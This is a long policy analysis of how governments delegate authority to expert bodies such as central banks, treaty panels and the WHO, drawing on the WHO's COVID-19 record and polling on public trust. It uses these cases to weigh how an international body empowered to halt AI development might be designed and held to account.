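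But the government sets the committee's inflation target, currently 2%, and the governor must write a public letter explaining why if inflation misses it by more than one percentage point. In an extreme emergency the Treasury may take back control of interest rates with Parliament's approval, though it has never done so. Parliament could also repeal the law that made the Bank independent.

The European Central Bank comes closer to letting experts command states. Its governing council sets one interest rate for every country that uses the euro, and the EU's treaties forbid council members to take instructions from governments. No euro country can opt out of a decision. All the EU's member states would have to agree to change the bank's mandate, which makes the bank much harder to correct than the Bank of England.

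The usual argument for central bank independence is that politicians are tempted to cut interest rates before an election and leave the inflation to their successors. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation without visibly slower growth. Adam Posen, another economist, replied that the link might not be causal, since countries with strong opponents of inflation could be more likely both to keep it low and to make their central banks independent. Independent central banks can also fail to keep inflation low, as in Britain, where it reached 11.1% in October 2022.

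### Why governments accept these arrangements

| Case | Who finds the facts | Who decides | Who must comply | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustments | Expert panels | The treaty's parties | Every party | Leave the treaty |
| Drug schedules (1961 treaty) | WHO expert committee | 53 governments | Every party | Leave the treaty |
| Codex food standards | Joint expert committee | Member governments | Nobody directly, but trade law raises the cost of stricter rules | Justify a stricter rule scientifically |
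| Bank of England interest rate | The Bank's staff and committee | The committee | Banks directly, and borrowers in effect | None for individuals, but Parliament can change the law |

State consent explains much of this authority. Governments joined the treaties voluntarily and agreed in advance to procedures that could produce decisions against them. This was fairly safe because the mandates were narrow. A government that accepted adjustments risked a faster timetable for chemicals it had already promised to cut, but not a ban on coal.

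Fair procedure matters too, and governments have fought over it. Under the original ozone treaty, an adjustment needed the support of parties that together used at least half of the controlled chemicals, so the largest users could block it. In 1990 governments replaced that test with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among all others. Governments would face a similar choice over AI. If votes depended on computing power, the United States and China could probably block any halt. If every country counted equally, countries with hardly any data centres could form a majority and order the rest to switch theirs off.

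Good results can strengthen a body's position, but its position cannot depend on them alone. Nearly every state still belongs to both the international drug control system and the ozone treaty, although few people would call drug control a success on the same scale.

Michael Zürn, a political scientist in Berlin, gives knowledge a larger role. In *A Theory of Global Governance* (2018), he describes *politically assigned epistemic authorities*, bodies that governments officially appoint for their expertise to interpret facts or rules. The WHO's drug committee fits this description well. Zürn argues that governments defer to such bodies because they recognise the limits of their own knowledge. Governments also keep monitoring these bodies and can stop deferring to them, so the bodies rely more on requests than on commands. He thinks this leaves them vulnerable, because they respond to criticism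 about fairness by pointing to their expertise.

Pouliot (2020), in *Global governance in the age of epistemic authority*, doubts that states defer to international organisations because the organisations "know better". He argues that politics often overrides rational argument, and that requests states can so easily contest are unlikely to create a lasting hierarchy. He also thinks much of global governance rests on inherited habits that governments follow without asking for reasons.

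The cannabis votes support Pouliot. If the commission had deferred to the WHO's knowledge, it would hardly have accepted one recommendation by two votes and rejected five. Codex members who voted against the ractopamine standard had the same scientific assessment as those who voted for it. But close votes are a biased sample, because they get attention when deference fails. The same drugs commission accepts most WHO recommendations on new synthetic drugs with little opposition. Zürn's account seems to describe routine decisions well, while Pouliot's is better for decisions that threaten something governments care about, as an AI halt would.

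Relying on experts can also hide the real dispute. Jan Eijking, a historian of international organisations at Oxford, gives an early example in *Beyond ‘Following the Experts’* (Changing Global Orders). The international commission set up in 1855 to plan the Suez Canal needed engineers and geologists, but its technical work also diverted attention from who owned the land and who had sovereignty over it. Eijking concludes that international organisations need sources of legitimacy besides expertise, including fair representation and fair burden-sharing.

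### Holding experts to account

Even experts who only advise can mislead the people who rely on them. In *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise*, Cathrine Holst and Anders Molander start from the view that modern democracies cannot do without experts. They ask how people who cannot follow an expert's reasoning can still check whether the expert is doing the job properly.

Some of Holst and Molander's mechanisms target experts' behaviour. A government can require experts to publish their evidence, and can decline to reappoint those who have a stake in the outcome or a record of poor work. Other mechanisms test experts' judgements. Experts might have to defend a report before colleagues, then before people from other disciplines, officials, legislators and the public, and state what they do not know. The remaining mechanisms improve the conditions in which experts work. People working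 alone tend to look for arguments that support what they already believe, and a group of like-minded people may reinforce the error, so Holst and Molander want teams that draw on different disciplines and approaches.

The ozone panels already use several of these methods. Their members follow a conflict-of-interest code. Anyone may comment on a technical committee's report, and the committee's chairs must respond to the comments. But the panel on technology and economics admits no observers to its meetings. This need not be a fault, because, as Holst and Molander acknowledge, publicity can make experts argue worse as well as better.

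They also answer Estlund's objection that people will always dispute who the experts are. Even if some cases are hard to judge, there is still a difference between people who know a subject and people who don't. Outsiders can use indirect evidence to tell them apart, such as past performance, personal interests, how well each side answers the other, and whether other experts agree. But agreement counts for little if the experts are repeating one another instead of checking the evidence independently.

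These checks work best against factual errors and hidden interests. Honest experts can still disagree because they weigh the same evidence differently, and disclosing conflicts of interest won't settle who is right. Governments can also use the checks to control experts. Christensen and Stine Hesstvedt found that politicians and officials deliberately steer expert groups, sometimes by intervening in their discussions. A body with the power to halt AI would need to answer to governments without letting them rewrite its estimate of the danger.

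### Would an AI halt meet Tucker's conditions?

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that expertise alone does not justify a democracy giving power to officials whom voters cannot remove, because ministers can take expert advice in public and still make the decision themselves. He argues that a better reason is that elected politicians sometimes cannot keep a promise the public wants them to keep.

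Tucker would let a legislature delegate a task to an independent agency only if several conditions hold. The legislature must be able to state the goal clearly enough to monitor it, and must be able to supervise the agency. The public's preferences about the goal must be reasonably settled. The agency's tools must be likely to work, and there must be outside experts who can judge its performance. The agency must not have to make major choices about society's values or about who gains and who loses. Its officials must care enough about their reputations to pursue the goal.

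An AI halt would raise a problem that independent central banks also address, which is how to keep governments to their promises. A government might sincerely agree to stop and then be tempted to restart when a rival seemed to be catching up. But an independent central bank protects a promise from the government that made it, whereas states in an AI race would mainly need assurance about one another. Reliable inspectors might provide that assurance without any power to decide when AI should stop.

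The condition of a clear goal is much harder to meet. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, so anyone can see whether a central bank has hit its target. Parliament could not monitor a goal like "prevent an AI catastrophe" in the same way, since a year without a catastrophe would not prove that the agency had done its job. Governments could instead limit computing power, which inspectors could measure. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, since better methods can produce a more capable system with the same machines. The ozone treaty, by contrast, lists an estimated ozone-depleting potential for each chemical. Halon-1301, for instance, is rated ten times as high as the main CFCs, so governments can compare a tonne of one with a tonne of the other. Nobody can say with similar confidence how much danger a given amount of computing adds.

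A halt body would therefore have to keep revising its limit, and each time it would have to judge how much risk to accept. Public preferences about that risk are not settled in the way Tucker requires. Almost everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, just as almost everyone dislikes high inflation, but this agreement does not determine the threshold for a halt. Opinions about the right threshold might also change quickly as people came to depend on AI or to fear it. If they did, some states might try to change the limit and others might break it, as has happened with the drug treaties.

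The halt does worst on the question of who gains and who loses. Central banks also help some people at the expense of others. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court held that the European Central Bank had not shown that it had properly weighed the effects of its bond purchases on groups such as savers and tenants. A long AI halt would have much larger distributional effects. It could preserve the lead of whichever country was ahead when it began, deprive others of an industry they were about to build, and alter the military balance. Tucker would leave choices of that size to elected politicians.

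Supervision would also be difficult, because there is no world legislature to provide it. A meeting of governments could do some of this work, as it does under the ozone treaty, but some of those governments would own or depend on the companies being inspected.

The narrower task of checking data centres against a limit that governments themselves had set would come closer to passing, and outside engineers could check the inspectors' work. Emergencies would remain a problem. Tucker wants the law to specify in advance what an agency may do when a crisis pushes it beyond its normal powers. Such a crisis is an exception for a central bank, but a halt body might spend years on routine inspections and then face one emergency that mattered more than the rest of its work. Governments would have to decide beforehand who could act, and for how long, without knowing what the emergency would look like.

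## What did the WHO do during COVID-19, and what could it order?

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are an attempt by governments to agree in advance who may act in an epidemic that nobody can foresee. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after SARS, a deadly coronavirus, spread from China to more than two dozen countries. COVID-19 has been the hardest test of these rules so far.

### How the alarm works

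The IHR bind 196 states, according to the WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). Officials in the affected country must assess an urgent outbreak within 48 hours. If they think it could justify a PHEIC, the formal alarm, they must tell the WHO within another 24 hours. An outbreak qualifies if at least two of these are true: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could well spread abroad, and it could well lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

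WHO staff scan news reports and other open sources for outbreaks without waiting for a government to report one, and they can ask the government to verify what they find. They cannot investigate inside a country without its government's permission.

The Director-General then convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts, chosen from a standing roster. The affected state may present its views to the committee. The committee advises on whether to declare a PHEIC, and the Director-General decides. If he declares one, he issues temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless he renews them.

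States may ignore these recommendations, as the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response noted in *COVID-19* (2021). Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led the panel, which Tedros had set up at the request of member states.

States that go further than the WHO advises do have a duty to explain why. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) reminded them that a government that holds up travellers or goods for more than 24 hours must send the WHO its public health reasons within 48 hours, and that the WHO may ask it to reconsider. In early 2020, then, a government had to give the WHO its reasons for closing its border, but not for doing nothing. The drafters of the regulations placed the duty on restrictions because governments would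 hide their outbreaks if every outbreak led to a trade boycott.

### The first three weeks

The WHO heard about the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 by three routes, according to the Independent Panel. Health officials in Taiwan sent an email asking for information, an online disease-tracking service picked up a Chinese news report, and the WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from Wuhan's health commission. None of these was a formal notification from the Chinese government. The WHO asked China for details on 1 January, formally requested verification on 3 January and alerted all governments on 5 January.

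The WHO was much less clear about whether people could catch the virus from one another. On 14 January it posted on Twitter that preliminary Chinese investigations had found "no clear evidence" of this. The same day Maria Van Kerkhove, a WHO epidemiologist, told reporters that limited spread was possible, especially within families. On 20 January Chinese experts confirmed on television that the virus was spreading between people and had infected health workers.

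Doctors in Wuhan had seen signs of human-to-human transmission much earlier. On 26 December they treated a woman who had been to the seafood market linked to many of the first cases. Her husband and son hadn't been there, but their chest scans showed similar patterns. The Independent Panel concluded that the evidence in December wasn't definitive, but that human-to-human transmission already looked likely by the end of the month.

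Critics say the WHO should have warned the world sooner. The Lancet COVID-19 Commission, an expert group convened by the medical journal, concluded in 2022 that the WHO had been too cautious and too slow on this and on several later questions. Taiwan, which China keeps out of the WHO, said its email had hinted at human-to-human transmission by mentioning that patients were in isolation. The WHO replied that the email had not mentioned this kind of transmission, and that the WHO itself had raised the possibility and told health workers how to protect themselves.

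The WHO's post accurately described what China had reported, but a health minister could easily have read it as reassurance. The Independent Panel thought the WHO could have told countries to assume that a new respiratory virus spreads between people until evidence showed otherwise. That advice would have required no new data, but it would have departed from the WHO's usual practice under the IHR of advising on the balance of existing evidence.

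China also controlled most of the evidence. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome of the virus by 2 January, but no complete sequence was public until 11 January. In June 2020 the Associated Press published excerpts from recordings of internal WHO meetings that January, in which officials complained that China was giving them too little information. In public, the WHO was praising China's openness, and other governments were relying on it to tell them how good China's information was. The WHO's defenders say it would have lost what access it had if it had quarrelled with Beijing, which may be true.

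### A committee split in half

The Emergency Committee first met on 22 January. Its chair, Didier Houssin, told reporters that the 16 members had split "50/50", according to ContagionLive's *Wuhan coronavirus outbreak PHEIC decision delayed*. Half wanted an emergency declared because cases were rising, while the rest thought it was too early. Down To Earth's *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020) reported that those who wanted to wait pointed to the few cases outside China and thought the Chinese authorities seemed to be on the right track.

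Tedros called the members back the next day, after Wuhan had announced that it was closing its public transport. By then they knew of 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths in China. They also knew that the virus was spreading between people, and a preliminary estimate suggested that each infected person passed it on to between 1.4 and 2.5 others. They again advised against a declaration. Several members found a PHEIC too "restrictive and binary", according to the published statement (WHO, 2020), because the only options were to declare one or not. They asked the WHO to consider adding an intermediate level of alert.

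Tedros followed their advice. He said the outbreak was an emergency in China but not yet a global one, and flew to Beijing. On 30 January the committee changed its mind and he declared a PHEIC. China had 7,711 confirmed cases by then, nearly fourteen times as many as a week earlier, though part of that rise came from better testing. The committee heard of 83 cases in 18 other countries, a figure the WHO later raised to 98.

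The Independent Panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency declaration by 22 January. American officials went further and accused Tedros of deferring to China. They could point to the committee's statement of 30 January, which asked the world to see the declaration "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China". But President Trump had also publicly thanked China for its transparency a few days earlier.

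In its reply to the Lancet commission, the WHO stressed that Tedros had acted on the committee's advice both times. This explains the delay but doesn't fully excuse it, because the decision was his. In July 2022 he declared a PHEIC over mpox, although nine committee members opposed it and six supported it. He could have declared one in January 2020, when the committee was evenly divided.

The eight days may not have mattered. Clark said in *World could have prevented COVID-19 catastrophe* that, given how little governments did after the declaration, "we might still have ended up in the same place".

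### Travel

When the WHO declared the PHEIC, it advised countries not to restrict travel or trade. The United States announced the next day that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China, and dozens of other countries also imposed restrictions. Trump later called the WHO's opposition to travel restrictions disastrous.

The WHO had arguments for its position on travel bans, which can hold up medical supplies and staff and punish a country for reporting an outbreak. The Independent Panel found that the WHO was hindered by its own regulations, under which travel restrictions should be a last resort, according to a BBC account summarised by Medical Brief.

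Later research partly supported both sides of the dispute over travel bans. Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that closing Wuhan slowed the epidemic elsewhere in China by only three to five days, but cut the number of cases reaching other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February. They also found that even severe travel restrictions made only a modest difference unless countries reduced transmission at home. New Zealand did both and kept the virus out for long periods. Travel bans could therefore delay the virus, and the WHO was too dismissive of them, but most governments that delayed it in February wasted the extra time.

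### The lost month

The WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March, when it knew of about 118,000 cases in 114 countries. Many people thought this was scandalously late. The announcement had no legal effect, because the IHR at that time neither used nor defined the word "pandemic". The WHO had already issued its highest official alert six weeks earlier, and it said it was now using the word partly because it was alarmed by governments' inaction.

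The Independent Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". On 30 January the Emergency Committee had said that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated and treated patients, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing. Only a minority of countries took these measures comprehensively. Many took concerted action only in March, after the WHO had called the outbreak a pandemic.

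By March 2020, hospitals were filling up in several countries, and ministers could see on television what was coming. They might have acted then whatever the WHO had called the outbreak, so their response doesn't show that the word "pandemic" succeeded where the earlier legal declaration of an emergency had failed.

The Panel gave two reasons for the inaction. Many governments didn't grasp how serious the threat was or know what to do about it. While the danger remained uncertain, waiting also seemed less damaging than acting. A minister who closed schools in February would have visibly lost political support at once, and if the closures had worked, he would have had little evidence of the benefit.

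The Panel also reviewed the responses of 28 countries. Those that recognised the threat early and acted comprehensively, including South Korea, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, did much better than those that waited. Measures of preparedness had not predicted which countries would do well. The United States ranked first in the Global Health Security Index, an academic comparison of how ready countries were. The Panel thought such measures gave too little weight to political leadership and trust in government.

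The Panel did not specifically blame China or Tedros, who had set it up. Lawrence Gostin, a health lawyer at Georgetown University, thought this was a weakness, according to Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021). The Panel did have access to the WHO's internal documents, though, and it admitted that it was judging with hindsight.

### Masks and the air

For the first months of the pandemic, the WHO told healthy people in the community that they did not need to wear masks. It said there was no good evidence that masks protected them, and worried that wearers would neglect other precautions and that health workers would run out of masks. Tedros warned in early February that deliveries of masks and protective suits faced delays of four to six months. On 5 June the WHO changed its advice and told governments to encourage masks where the virus was spreading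 widely and people couldn't keep apart.

Critics complained that the WHO had treated a lack of evidence as a reason not to act, although a mask costs little and does hardly any harm. They also thought it had confused the claim that masks didn't work for the public with the claim that hospitals needed them more. The WHO's defenders can point out that the evidence was thin and remained mixed. In a later trial across some 600 villages in Bangladesh, a campaign to promote masks reduced symptomatic infections by only about 9%. The WHO's caution about how well masks worked was therefore easier to defend than its advice not to wear them.

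The WHO did worse on how the virus spreads. On 28 March 2020 it posted on social media, under the heading "FACT", that COVID-19 was not airborne. It held that people caught the virus mainly from droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or two, and from contaminated surfaces. If the virus also lingers indoors in tiny floating particles, keeping a metre apart and washing hands aren't enough, and ventilation matters a great deal.

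There was already some evidence of airborne spread. At a choir rehearsal in Washington State on 10 March, one singer with symptoms appears to have infected up to 52 of the 60 others present, according to an investigation published in May. In July, 239 scientists signed an open letter asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread. The WHO then conceded that it couldn't rule this out in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, but it didn't say plainly in its public advice until the spring of 2021 that people could catch the virus from particles lingering in indoor air.

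The WHO's defenders say specialists in infection control had long reserved the word "airborne" for a few diseases, such as measles and tuberculosis, and wanted strong evidence before adding another. That would justify saying the question was open, but not issuing a flat denial labelled as fact. Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's chief scientist, said as she was leaving in 2022 that the WHO should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier.

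### The search for the virus's origin

In 2020 member states asked the WHO to find out where the virus came from. A joint team of international and Chinese experts worked in China in January and February 2021. In its March report, the team called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Tedros publicly disagreed, saying that the possibility needed more investigation and that the team had struggled to get raw data. That July China rejected his plan for a second phase, which would have included audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

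Tedros then set up a permanent group of 27 outside scientists, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). In its latest full report, published on 27 June 2025, the group concluded that the weight of available evidence suggested the virus had passed to humans from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. But CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* reported that the group couldn't rule out a laboratory accident. According to the WHO (2025), China had still not handed over hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about the work and safety conditions at its laboratories.

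One member had resigned and three had asked for their names to be removed from the report. In 2026 the other 23 restated the conclusion in *Nature*, adding that there could be no certainty without more data. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins* excerpts their article. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026) replied in *WHO wordplay on COVID origins* that they shouldn't have favoured an animal origin at all if so much data was missing.

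He goes too far, because scientists can say which way the existing evidence points while admitting that more could change their minds. But he's right that the missing evidence isn't a random sample. A government with an interest in the answer holds the records that would best confirm or rule out an accident, so SAGO's failure to find proof of one tells us little.

Even specialists can overestimate the WHO's power to collect evidence. When the WHO repeated its appeal for data in March 2026, the Indian virologist T. Jacob John said he was "amused", because it must surely have all the evidence by now, according to ETV Bharat's *WHO Calls On All Nations To Share Evidence* (2026). He supposed that the WHO must have gone and collected the evidence itself, which it has no right to do.

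### Would more power have helped?

People often blame the WHO's record on its weakness, but that explains only part of it.

| Episode | Main cause of the trouble | What more power might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about human transmission | China held the data, and the WHO waited for proof | A right to inspect could have produced evidence sooner |
| Eight-day delay before the PHEIC | A cautious judgement | Nothing, as Tedros already had the power to declare one |
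| Inaction in February | The WHO could only advise, and governments chose to wait | Binding orders could have helped if governments had obeyed them |
| Denial of airborne spread | A scientific error | It could have made the error compulsory |
| Unfinished inquiry into the origin | China withheld data | A right to inspect could have helped if China had honoured it |

If the WHO's recommendations of 30 January had been binding, governments would have had to start tracing contacts and isolating patients at once, which might have saved many lives. They would also have had to keep their borders open, so New Zealand and Australia would have broken the law when they turned away travellers from China in early February. If the early advice on masks had been binding too, countries that had told everyone to wear them would have had to stop. Because the WHO could only advise, governments could ignore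 good advice or improve on bad advice, and the rest of the world could compare the results.

That comparison would be harder to make with AI, because a halt works only if everyone joins it. A body that could order a halt would therefore need another way to find out if it was wrong.

A right to inspect looks more useful to the WHO than a right to give orders, at least for the two episodes in which China controlled access to the facts. The Independent Panel recommended giving the WHO access to outbreak sites at short notice, standing visas for its experts, and authority to publish what it learned without asking the government concerned. Amanda Glassman of the Center for Global Development largely agreed with the Panel's diagnosis but wondered whether such a right would work in practice, according to PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts*. A government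 willing to hide an outbreak may also refuse to let inspectors in.

### What governments changed

Between the influenza pandemic of 2009 and the Panel's work, at least 11 other panels and commissions had written 16 reports on how to prepare for the next pandemic, and governments had never carried out most of the recommendations.

Member states went further this time and proposed over 300 amendments to the IHR. Some early proposals would have moved the WHO closer to giving orders. One would have deleted the word "non-binding" from the definition of its recommendations, and another would have had states undertake to follow them. Governments dropped both and adopted a much shorter set of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. These took effect in most member states on 19 September 2025.

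According to MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025), the amendments let the Director-General declare a "pandemic emergency", a new highest level of alert, when a disease threatens to spread across borders and overwhelm health systems and meets other conditions. In January 2020, the experts had asked for a level below the PHEIC so that they could raise a lesser alarm earlier, but the amendments added one above it. The new alert encourages governments to act but doesn't compel them. The South Centre (2025), a think tank run jointly by developing countries, concluded that the amendments give the WHO no new powers.

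The Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, is more explicit. It states that nothing in it gives the WHO or its Director-General authority to direct or change any country's laws or policies, including those on travel bans, vaccine mandates and lockdowns. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries supported the text, none opposed it and 11 abstained.

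The agreement isn't yet in force because governments left the hardest part to an annex. Countries that find a dangerous virus are supposed to share samples and genetic data quickly, and in return they should get a fair share of the vaccines and medicines that companies develop from them. Under the main text, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO a fifth of their output during a pandemic emergency, with at least half of that donated. The annex has to set out how this system will work, and states can't sign or ratify the agreement until they have agreed on the annex, according to the WHO (2026).

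Developed countries want companies and researchers to be able to look up genetic sequences anonymously. Developing countries object that nobody could then hold the users to their obligations, as Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported. Delegates missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex, and Suerie Moon (2026), in *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty*, described a gloomy mood at the talks. In September they were still discussing which laboratories and databases should take part and even how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential", according to Nithin Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. In November they said again that they would finish in time for the May 2027 Assembly, as WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize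 Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) recorded.

### The backlash

Some people still thought that the WHO was trying to take over their countries. In July 2025 the United States formally rejected the IHR amendments, which an earlier administration had helped negotiate. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, objected that the amendments would let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions, but the text gives it no such power. Opponents could still worry that a higher level of alert would put more pressure on governments to follow the WHO's advice, but that objection concerns the WHO's influence rather than its legal authority.

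By then the United States was already withdrawing from the WHO. Trump had first given notice in July 2020, but President Biden cancelled it before it took effect. Trump ordered withdrawal again in January 2025, citing the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, its lack of independence from member states' political influence, and the size of American payments. The order also took the United States out of the talks on the Pandemic Agreement.

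The complaint about independence is serious, since the WHO did depend on China's goodwill in January 2020. But the United States' departure does nothing to reduce that dependence. The Independent Panel proposed remedies such as a right to inspect and a single seven-year term for the Director-General, who would then never have to court governments for re-election. These remedies all need the support of member states, and the United States had been one of the most powerful.

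Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would leave as well. President Javier Milei's spokesman complained about some states' political influence over the WHO, and about a pandemic policy that he said had given Argentines the longest lockdown in history. Argentina's own government had imposed that lockdown, and the WHO had no power to order or end it.

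## How did public trust in the WHO change?

Most Americans trusted the WHO when the pandemic began. By June 2020 fewer did, and Republicans and Democrats disagreed sharply about whether to trust it. Later changes, and changes in other countries, are harder to establish because pollsters have seldom asked the same question about the WHO twice in the same country.

### American opinion in early 2020

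The highest early American figure comes from *International Cooperation Around Coronavirus* (2020), a poll for the Better World Campaign, a group that promotes American support for the UN. In that poll, 77% of Americans trusted the WHO "a lot" or "some" to manage the response to international outbreaks. The pollsters interviewed 2,200 adults online on 6–9 March but asked fewer than 600 of them this question.

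Other polls that month gave lower numbers. Ipsos (2020) found that 71% trusted the WHO for accurate information about the outbreak. A SurveyMonkey poll for the news site Axios found that 66% trusted the WHO to protect the country from a major outbreak. About 7,925 people answered that poll on 9–13 March, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *In feds they trust* (2020).

The non-partisan Pew Research Center surveyed 10,957 American adults between 29 April and 5 May 2020, after Trump had halted American payments to the WHO. *Americans' views on World Health Organization split along partisan lines* (Moncus and Connaughton, 2020) reports that only 46% thought the WHO had done at least a good job of dealing with the COVID-19 outbreak. A few weeks later, YouGov found that the share of Americans who trusted the WHO's medical advice had fallen from 50% to 43% in one week.

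| Poll | Date in 2020 | What people said about the WHO | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better World Campaign | 6–9 March | Trust it to manage the response to international outbreaks | 77% |
| Ipsos | March | Trust it for accurate information | 71% |
| SurveyMonkey | 9–13 March | Trust it to protect the country from a major outbreak | 66% |
| Moncus and Connaughton | 29 April–5 May | Trust its information at least a fair amount | 59% |
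| Moncus and Connaughton | 29 April–5 May | It has done at least a good job | 46% |
| YouGov | Week before the withdrawal announcement | Trust its medical advice | 50% |
| YouGov | Just after the announcement | Trust its medical advice | 43% |

Different wording could account for a large part of the apparent fall in trust from 77% in March to 46% in May. The people who answered in March were saying what they expected of the WHO, while those who answered in May were judging what it had done. In Pew's survey, the same people's answers to the two questions differed by 13 points in the same week. The two questions about information are more alike and suggest a drop of perhaps ten points, though the pollsters worded even those differently.

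Only the YouGov figures in the table come from asking the same question twice. Trump had announced on 29 May that the United States would leave the WHO. Trust in its medical advice fell by seven points, but distrust rose by only one, from 27% to 28%, so most of the shift was towards having no opinion. Favourable views of the WHO fell by 12 points. They fell in every political group, but unfavourable views rose significantly only among Republicans, from 57% to 63%. YouGov's weekly polls for *The Economist* usually cover about 1,500 people, so a seven-point fall is larger than chance would normally produce, but two polls a week apart can't show whether it lasted.

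### American opinion since then

In February 2021, Pew surveyed 2,596 people, again asking about the WHO's handling of the pandemic. 55% thought it was doing a good job and 42% a bad one, according to Pew Research Center's *4 facts about Americans’ views of the World Health Organization*. This doesn't show a recovery from 46% in 2020, because Pew had changed the possible answers. Lukewarm respondents could answer "only fair" in 2020, which counted against the WHO, but had to choose between good and bad in 2021.

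Pew did repeat a different question, about whether the United States benefits from belonging to the WHO. In April 2024, 25% of 3,600 adults thought it benefited a great deal, eight points fewer than in 2021. About a third thought it benefited a fair amount, and 38% saw little or no benefit. This is better evidence of a decline than most comparisons people make, but the question is about the value of membership, and an American could think that the WHO tells the truth and still consider it a poor use of money.

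In November 2025 the survey firm Verasight asked 1,000 US adults which source of public health information they had most confidence in. *Americans can't agree on which public-health source to trust most* reported that 18% chose international organisations such as the WHO, more than chose any other single source, including the federal government at 15%. Another 22% had confidence in none of the sources, and 15% trusted them all equally. Respondents could pick only one answer, so the poll doesn't show that just 18% of Americans trust the WHO.

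During Trump's second term, the Program for Public Consultation's *Bipartisan Majorities Oppose US Disengaging from UN Agencies* found that most Republicans and most Democrats wanted the United States to belong to eight major UN agencies, including the WHO. Yet in Pew's 2024 survey, only 38% of Republicans saw much benefit in WHO membership. Opinion may have changed between the two surveys, but the method probably matters too. The programme, based at the University of Maryland, typically briefs people and presents arguments on both sides before asking for their view. Republicans who had just read a case for the WHO might well view it more favourably than those who had only heard their party's leaders discuss it.

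### Opinion in other countries

Outside the United States, people mostly trusted the WHO during the pandemic. *Understanding Vaccine Hesitancy in the Context of COVID-19*, a survey of seventeen countries and territories, found that in most of them more than 70% of people had "some" or "a lot" of confidence in it.

 Hong Kong, at 48%, and Taiwan, at 22%, were the only places below half.

*Risk communication during COVID-19* found that 59.8% of people surveyed in seven European countries trusted the WHO's information about COVID-19 and 15.5% did not. Trust was highest in Denmark, at 64.7%, and lowest in France, at 49.9%. Trust looks lower here than in the seventeen-country survey partly because the researchers used a stricter definition of trust, counting only people who chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale.

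In June 2021 the polling firm Morning Consult asked 1,000 adults in each of six European countries and Australia whether they trusted the WHO to be honest about where the virus came from. *In Much of the West, Public Places Most Trust in WHO* reported that between 51% and 69% did, depending on the country. Of 2,200 adults polled in the United States, 56% trusted the WHO on this, about the same share as trusted American intelligence agencies. In the other seven countries, only about one person in five trusted the Chinese government on the question.

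Many of these people rejected the conclusion of the WHO's own mission to China, which had judged a laboratory leak extremely unlikely. In every country except the Netherlands, more people believed in a leak than in natural spread from animals, by 56% to 15% in France. Tedros had questioned the mission's conclusion too, so people could trust the WHO and doubt the report without contradicting themselves. Even so, the poll is a reason not to assume that people who trust a body believe its findings.

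### A natural experiment in 40 countries

In *The effect of COVID-19 on public confidence in the World Health Organization*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2022) tried to isolate the pandemic's effect. They used the World Values Survey, an international project that was partway through a round of interviews when COVID-19 appeared. Their sample was 44,775 people in 40 countries. Of those interviewed between 2017 and 2019, 59.1% had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in the WHO, compared with 75.5% of those interviewed in 2020.

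Confidence therefore seems to have risen, but the survey normally visits each country only once in a round, so the two groups came largely from different countries. Guo and colleagues instead used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how confidence varied between hard-hit and lightly hit countries, and then tested whether that pattern was different after the pandemic began. In simplified form, their model was:

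log-odds of confidence = *a* + *b* × period + *c* × severity + *d* × (period × severity) + personal characteristics

Here *period* is 0 for interviews before 2020 and 1 for interviews in 2020, and *severity* is the share of a country's population with a recorded infection, in standard deviations from the average. The key term, *d*, is the extra link between severity and confidence once the pandemic had begun, and it was strongly negative. With each additional standard deviation of severity, the odds of having confidence in the WHO were multiplied by 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.61).

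Guo and colleagues describe this odds ratio of 0.54 as cutting the likelihood of confidence by about half, which exaggerates the drop because odds are not percentages. If 75% of people are confident, the odds are 3 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.54 gives 1.62 to 1, or about 62%. That is a fall of 13 percentage points, whereas halving the percentage would be a fall of about 37.

The result held without the United States, so the American quarrel with the WHO can't be the whole cause. Measuring severity by deaths instead of infections made the effect much smaller. The multiplier was then 0.82, which would lower 75% only to 71%.

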